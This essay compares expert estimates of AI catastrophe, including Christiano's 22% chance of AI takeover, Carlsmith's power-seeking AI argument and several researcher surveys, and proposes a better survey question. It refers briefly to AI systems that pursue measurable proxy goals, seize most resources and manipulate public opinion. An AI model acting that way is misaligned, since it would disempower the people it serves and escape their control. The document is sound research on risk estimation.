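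MacAskill's reasons for raising his estimate apply poorly to Christiano's scenario, because they depend on people deliberately aiming at a good future. In Part I, most resources belong to AI systems that aim at something else. Anyone who accepts MacAskill's reasoning should probably expect less than 5% to 10% from a future run largely on proxies.

MacAskill's average covers all surviving futures, including those in which AI does what people want. It may leave out Part I, because he counts humanity as surviving only if it avoids a near-total loss of value this century, and he gives permanent disempowerment as an example of such a loss. Clarke's 1% world might or might not count as one. The average would also be 0.07 whether every surviving future were worth that much or seven in a hundred were as good as possible and the rest worthless.

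Even rough figures like these affect what people should work on. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a future in which it survives is worth 0.1 on average, where the best possible future is worth 1. Removing every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much. With a 99% chance of survival and an average value of 0.01, the ratio would be 9,801.

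### Christiano's guesses about doom

In April 2023 Christiano published his guesses about "doom", because people kept quoting one number for several outcomes. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* lists these guesses and their components. In these guesses, "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Chance | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by later systems that AI builds |
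| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% other mass death, 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

Subtracting the probability of the second outcome from that of the third leaves 26%. So in more than half of the futures Christiano considers irreversibly bad, most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives. An estimate of extinction risk alone would not count those futures.

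He didn't estimate how much value these futures lose, and the expected loss depends heavily on that number. If a takeover loses all of the future's value, a 22% chance of one lowers the expected value by 22 percentage points. If unaligned AI recovers 25% of that loss, as he guessed in 2018, the drop is 16.5 points, and if it recovers 90%, the drop is about 2 points.

Christiano warned that his guesses change from day to day, and that he might say 33% on one day and 66% on another. A commenter objected to sorting futures into good ones and irreversibly bad ones, because a future in which an immortal dictator rules for a thousand years and is then succeeded by a far better society would fit neither group.

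The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treated severity as a separate step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the argument for AI catastrophe into six claims and gave the last one, that disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe, a 95% chance of being true if the other five were. He put the chance of all six being true by 2070 at about 5%, which he raised to over 10% in 2022. The 95% is one of the few published numbers about how bad losing control would be, but it is the chance that the loss would be large enough to count as an existential catastrophe, and it concerns almost complete disempowerment. It doesn't measure the value of a future in which humans keep a small share of power.

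### Two surveys of AI safety researchers

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett published *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* in 2021, a month before Clarke published his list of four worlds. They had sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 (56%) replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios was responsible.

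One of the five scenarios was Part I of *What failure looks like*. In the description, AI systems pursue easy-to-measure goals and humanity permanently loses "some influence over the future". For each of the five, the median answer was between 10% and 12.5% and the mean was between 15% and 18%. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20%. Individual answers varied widely, and for every scenario at least one person gave 70% or more. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die).

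These answers can't show how bad Part I would be, because the question assumes a catastrophe. Someone who thought Part I was very likely but would usually turn out fairly well could still give it a low number.

Rob Bensinger's *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021) covered a question closer to Clarke's. Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 (about 38%) replied. He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" for each of two reasons. The median answer was 20% (mean 30%) for too little technical safety research, and 30% (mean 40%) for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted.

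Respondents' answers depended on how they read the wording. One person, who answered 20% to both questions, wasn't sure whether "drastically less" meant a great future that could have been far greater or the destruction of the world, and chose a compromise between the two. Another gave 50% to the second question but thought 15% was more accurate on a narrow reading. A third also gave 50%, counting futures in which AI leads people to want something arbitrary and then satisfies that want. This is close to Christiano's scenario, although the respondent doubted that it was a central example of lost value.

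Bensinger later said he would have preferred to include a number. He had left the phrase vague partly because the exact threshold hardly matters to someone who expects a failure with AI to lose at least 98% of the future's value. But the threshold matters a great deal to anyone who takes seriously Clarke's question of whether such a failure could lose much less than that.

In the discussion under Bensinger's results, a member of Clarke's team reported that their respondents put the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. That median was a third of the one Bensinger found for the risk from AI systems not doing what people wanted, even though the Clarke team's definition was broader. It included deliberate misuse, which should have made the estimates higher.

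Part of the difference may come from who replied. MIRI employees, whose mean answer to Bensinger's second question was 80%, were 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in his survey and 1 of 43 in Clarke's. The format may also have mattered. Bensinger let people write any number, while Clarke's team offered a list of percentages with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of what members of a small field believed then than of what its members believe now.

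### AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group, people who publish at leading machine learning conferences, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. One question assumes that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, respondents divide 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good (e.g., rapid growth in human flourishing), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (e.g., human extinction).

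In the 2016 survey, the median probabilities were 20% for extremely good outcomes, 25% for good, 10% for bad and 5% for extremely bad. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. About 68% of them thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

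The AI Impacts survey is the only one of these that offers answers between wonderful and terrible, but its question is about AI's effect on humanity, not about what humanity could have had. A researcher who expects the 1% world, with splendid lives for everyone in it, could correctly tell AI Impacts that the effect would be extremely good and Bensinger that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been.

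AI Impacts also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. In 2023 the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, among 1,321 people who got this version of the question. AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. For that survey, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them.

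Neither figure separates the probability of extinction from the probability of disempowerment. Respondents must also decide for themselves whether humanity losing control of 99% of the cosmos while living well is as severe as extinction.

The same survey also contains some evidence about Part I. When AI Impacts asked about the next thirty years, 77% of respondents said that AI's large-scale manipulation of public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI systems with badly set goals. Christiano's scenario involves both, but these answers don't separate how likely respondents thought each problem was from how much harm they thought it would do.

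### Who answers, and how the wording changes the answer

The share of invited researchers who replied to AI Impacts' surveys fell from about 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024. Grace and colleagues found that most groups replied to the 2023 survey at similar rates. This makes bias from traits like seniority and field less likely, but the people who replied may still have been more or less worried about AI than those who didn't. Portfolio adds that the 2024 survey probably had too few people from the leading AI companies, since those companies now publish less.

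In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell says she ignored her invitation to the survey and suspects that busy, senior people often do the same. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, also quoted there, doesn't think most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis. Who takes part can have a large effect on the results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question, about three times the researchers' mean.

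Estimates can also depend heavily on how a question is worded. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2042, but they didn't give a 50% chance that machines could automate every occupation until 2098. These similar questions about capability produced answers 56 years apart, so estimates of the value of the whole future are probably at least as sensitive to wording.

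People also confuse a probability with a share of respondents. The median expert in the 2016 survey gave an extremely catastrophic outcome a 5% chance, but Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* says that 5% of the experts predicted one. By contrast, the 9.7% in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* is a share of respondents. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 9.7% of them expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be extremely negative.

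### Why nobody should average these numbers

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practice continued. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

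The last column of this table shows whether the permanent 1% world would count towards each number, assuming its people live well and the rest of the cosmos is worthless.

| Estimate | What the number measures | Result | Does the 1% world count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, 2025 | Average value of surviving futures | 5–10% | Unclear, as it may not count as survival |
| Christiano, 2023 | Chance of an irreversibly bad future | 46% | Probably |
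| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Chance that Part I was the cause, given a catastrophe | Median 10–12.5% | Only if the loss is drastic |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Chance of drastically less value because AI doesn't do what its deployers wanted | Median 30% | Yes, on a linear view |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Chance of an extremely bad effect on humanity | Median 5% | Probably not |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 10% | Depends on the respondent |
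| Hubinger, 2026 | Chance of extinction within a decade | Over 10% | No |

Averaging these estimates would mix probabilities with amounts of value, and would count the same world as a disaster in one row and a success in another. The three results near 10% concern different events, so they don't confirm one another.

### A question that would help

A commenter on Bensinger's survey suggested asking what fraction of the future's value people expect to lose. That would remove the vague threshold, but the answers still wouldn't distinguish a flawed future from a terrible one. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the best attainable future is worth 1. One respondent is sure that the future will be worth 0.1, and another thinks 0.5 and −0.3 are equally likely. Both expect to lose 90% of the attainable value, but only the second thinks there is a 50% chance of an outcome worse than extinction.

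A better question would describe the scenario, fix both ends of the scale and ask for a spread of answers:

> Suppose AI systems pursuing measurable targets permanently control 99% of the resources within humanity's reach, and people control the other 1%. The whole future that follows is scored on a scale where extinction with no morally valuable successor is 0, the best future humanity could feasibly have reached is 100, and anything worse than extinction is below 0. How likely is each of these ranges, first assuming that twice the resources, equally well used, make twice the value, and then according to your own moral views: below −10, −10 to 0, 0 to 2, 2 to 10, 10 to 50, 50 to 90, and above 90? Separately, how likely is it that most people alive a century later, if they understood their situation, would prefer their lives to typical lives today?

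The question assumes the scenario, so answers don't depend on how likely respondents think it is. On the linear assumption, if the share run by proxy-pursuing AI systems is worthless, the score is at most 1. An answer above 2 therefore means the respondent expects those systems to produce something of value, and an answer below 0 means the respondent expects them to do serious harm. If two people agree on the linear version but disagree on the other, their disagreement is about ethics. The last part identifies futures that are good for the people in them but fall far short of what was possible.

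The list of ranges could influence people's answers, as the list of percentages may have done in Clarke's survey, so researchers should give some respondents a different list. They should also ask the same people again a few weeks later. If the answers change as much as Christiano says his do, much of the apparent disagreement between experts may be no larger than how much one expert's answers vary on different days.
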